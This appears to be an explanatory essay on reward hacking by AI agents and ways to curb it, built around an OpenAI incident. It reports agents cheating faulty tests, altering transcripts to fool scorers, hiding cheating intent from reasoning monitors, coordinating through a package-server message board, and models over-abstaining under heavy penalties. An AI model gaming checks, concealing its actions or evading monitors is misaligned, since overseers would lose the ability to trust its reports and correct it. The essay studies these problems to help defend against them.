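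Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the incident was more a failure of monitoring and systems engineering than of alignment. The ROME case supports the emphasis on ordinary network monitoring, since a firewall detected activity that did not show up in the training curves. But OpenAI did receive alerts. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop. Better monitoring would not have changed that decision, but a rule for when to halt a run might have.

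### Paying agents to report that a task cannot be done

If giving up scores the same as failing, an agent has no reason to stop. The obvious remedy is to reward an honest report. Suppose the report earns $r$, a pass earns 1 and a failed attempt costs $\lambda$. An attempt with a chance $p$ of passing is worth more than the report when

$$p > \frac{r+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Reward for the report | Cost of a failed attempt | The agent keeps trying if its chance of a pass exceeds |
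|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |

An agent's chance of passing a task includes its chance of passing by cheating. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0.2 for reporting that a task is impossible, an agent given an impossible task will still cheat if it has a 30% chance of fooling the grader. Raising the reward for reporting to 0.5 would stop this, but the agent would then also give up on every solvable task it had less than a 50% chance of passing.

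Experiments with question-answering models show how hard it is to set a penalty that discourages wrong answers without making the model abstain too often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Below a certain penalty, the model kept answering, because training made it accurate enough to earn more reward by answering than by abstaining before it learned to abstain. At 1.25 times that penalty, it abstained on 11% of the harder test problems and 1% of the rest, which is roughly what a developer would want. At four times the penalty, it declined even problems it had always solved before training.

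One way to avoid this is to tie the reward for abstaining to the question's difficulty. *TIAR* (2026) estimates the model's success rate $\hat p$ from several attempts at the same question and sets the reward for abstaining to $1 - 2\hat p$. This reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also measures difficulty in advance, and lowers the reward when the model refuses too often, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every time.

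A grader must also be able to tell a justified report from an excuse. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model both for abstaining and for correctly stating what information is missing. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems and kept its performance on answerable ones. For a cluster task, the equivalent would be a report that names the unreachable file or missing permission, which software could check.

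There is less evidence from coding agents, and it comes from changing instructions rather than rewards. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave a small model programming tasks with contradictory tests and let it submit its work as "done" or "not done". When the instructions forbade editing the tests and asked the model to say if the tests could not all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs. Without that request, it did so in eight of 12 runs, although half of those runs also put it under extra pressure. In the other four, it submitted its work as "done" but disclosed the problem.

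Agents that can report a faulty test may still cheat to pass it if they are told that passing counts as success. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test. The agents could report the test, and the rules forbade writing code just to pass it. Four of 68 agents broke this rule in the basic set-up, compared with 30 of 68 when agents also read that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Developers who give agents a way to report faults therefore also need to make clear that an honest report is an accepted result.

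### Removing tasks that cannot be solved

A developer could instead keep impossible tasks out of training. ROME's developers took a similar approach, measuring how often several models passed each of about 60,000 candidate tasks and keeping roughly 2,000 of moderate difficulty. They also removed tasks that depended on unreliable outside services or whose tests did not match their descriptions. The pass-rate filter would have excluded all 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks.

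Screening would also exclude some valuable tasks. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail and the task will look impossible. Dropping such tasks from an evaluation removes the ones that would reveal new abilities. Screening also can't catch tasks that become impossible later because a server fails or a network rule changes. And agents will encounter impossible tasks in use even if their training included none. It probably makes more sense to keep a small number of tasks that are impossible by design and reward honest reports on them, but none of the studies cited here tested this on agents that manage infrastructure.

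Agents also cheat when they are not stuck. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that seven agents cheated at rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. In Ghosh's main study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 attempts at coding tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. Across the three models tested, 16 of 55 cheats came before the agent had run any tests, and a long series of failures did not make cheating more likely.

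That seems to conflict with *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which found an internal signal in three other models that rises when a task goes badly and in the turns before a cheat. Both results could be right, because the signal may rise when an agent reads contradictory tests, before it has failed anything. If so, a limit on failed attempts would come too late to prevent many cheats. Moderate suppression of the signal reduced cheating in one model, but stronger suppression made the model read failing tests as passing.

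Screening should also cover the environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that agents repairing software often found the published fix instead of writing one. Before training, the developers removed leaked solutions from the sandboxes, then searched for remaining weaknesses and found many that the clean-up had missed.

### Penalties and concealment

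The simplest response to an out-of-scope action is to penalise it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for each detected hack kept a 7-billion-parameter model's hacking rate below 20% and preserved its honest performance. Removing examples of hacking from the data used before reinforcement learning worked even better, keeping hacking near zero throughout. Both methods need a way to recognise hacks, which the experiment was designed to provide.

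Outside such a testbed, a penalty applies only to the hacks that someone detects. If a successful cheat earns 1, a detected one costs $\lambda$, and the chance of detection is $d$, cheating is worth

$$(1-d) - \lambda d = 1 - (1+\lambda)\,d.$$

An agent can raise the expected value of cheating by making detection less likely. With a penalty of 1, reducing the chance of detection from 60% to 30% raises that value from −0.2 to 0.4, a gain of 0.6. With a penalty of 4, the same reduction raises it from −2.0 to −0.5, a gain of 1.5. A heavier penalty therefore deters an agent that can't hide its cheating, but also gives it a stronger incentive to learn to hide it.

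Vaid summarises an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the agents' reasoning and its assessment became part of the reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. A later study that Vaid cites found concealment even when the penalty depended only on the agents' final actions.

In the OpenAI incident, many agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts to conceal their actions, because they believed that the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in doing this, and that about 7% of transcripts contained small successful alterations. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs, but neither report explains the difference.

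A safer design bases penalties on records that the agent cannot edit. Ghosh kept a signed log of every tool call and a count of network activity outside the sandbox. Fixed rules applied to these records caught only 27 of the 55 cheats, because code written to satisfy one test looks much like other code. A language model that judged the same records caught all 55. The network count, however, was exact, and even included honest agents' attempts to install an ordinary software package, which a blanket penalty would have punished. For the actions that matter most to other tenants, such as outside connections and GPU use, records that the agent cannot edit are therefore a better basis for a penalty than the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can still be used to alert staff without affecting the reward.

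OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning, with alerts that let staff stop a run. It says this monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also plans to add reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. OpenAI doesn't specify in its plan whether these reward models will read the agents' reasoning. If they do, they could recreate the conditions of the Baker experiment.

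### Quotas on shared services

Quotas limit harm without requiring anyone to judge an agent's intentions. Suppose 1,000 agents share a package server that can handle 10,000 requests a minute. Limiting each agent to ten requests a minute keeps the total within the server's capacity, whatever the agents are doing. The limit also slows an honest agent that needs 50 packages at once, so operators might instead allow short bursts and cap each agent's hourly total.

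A quota like this could have prevented the overload on July 4, but only if the server could tell the agents apart. OpenAI had given many workloads the same login, though it has since stopped giving that login to new workloads. The quota would not have prevented the message board, because 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages over about five days, or roughly 12 a day each, which is far too few to trigger a limit on load.

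Stopping the messages requires separating the agents, for example by giving each one a read-only copy of the packages. Vaid's experiments suggest that separation is worth the effort. When agents shared a record of each other's work, a single accepted cheat raised one model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Even after a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record still cheated. The effect varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials. OpenAI's agents had no approved shared record, so these results are only indirect evidence about the board.

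### The user's prompt as a proxy

The gap between a score and its purpose remains after training ends. Suppose an operator of the invented service tells an agent to cut the bill by a tenth and keep the dashboard green. The agent removes the tenth replica, which makes 0.4% of requests late, and then raises the dashboard's warning threshold from 0.1% to 1%. The agent has followed the instruction literally, but the service is violating its SLO.

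*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes this as reward hacking "in userspace". The user's intention corresponds to the true reward, and the prompt corresponds to the proxy because it leaves out whatever the user took for granted or had already rejected. For example, an agent told to maximise test coverage may write tests that run every line of a program but check nothing.

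Stating the missing requirement can greatly reduce cheating. On 60 of Ghosh's impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times under the standard instructions, but only once when an extra sentence told it not to write special cases for the tests. It cheated six times when told instead that a person would review the work. Its success on solvable tasks did not change. In *BAITBENCH*, however, a general instruction to use valid methods lowered the cheating rate by only about six percentage points, from above 50%. Ghosh's most effective sentence probably worked better because it named the exact shortcut, which a user can seldom do in advance.

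Users can also check for cheating after a run. Belenky and colleagues trained a small neural network on records of agents at work, including their commands and written reasoning. It caught 83% of the hacks at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. On a subset of 442 runs, it caught 91%, compared with 71% for a large language model acting as judge, and they estimate that it cost about 10,000 times less. If 1% of a company's tasks involved hacking, though, only about one in seven flagged runs would actually contain a hack.

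The detector also depends on the agent's written reasoning. Without that text, it caught 9% of hacks, and a version trained only on commands and their output caught 23%. When another model rewrote the reasoning of 30 detected hacks in neutral language, the detector missed seven. The hacks in the data came from agents told to cheat, so the detector may do worse on agents that cheat unprompted.

Asking the agent to report what it did takes even less effort. Ghosh ended each run by requesting a final report to the user, and in all 55 cases of cheating the agent said what it had done. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 cheats. Operators could add this request to every task today. The reports would become unreliable if developers penalised agents for admitting to cheating, because training would then favour agents that leave it out.
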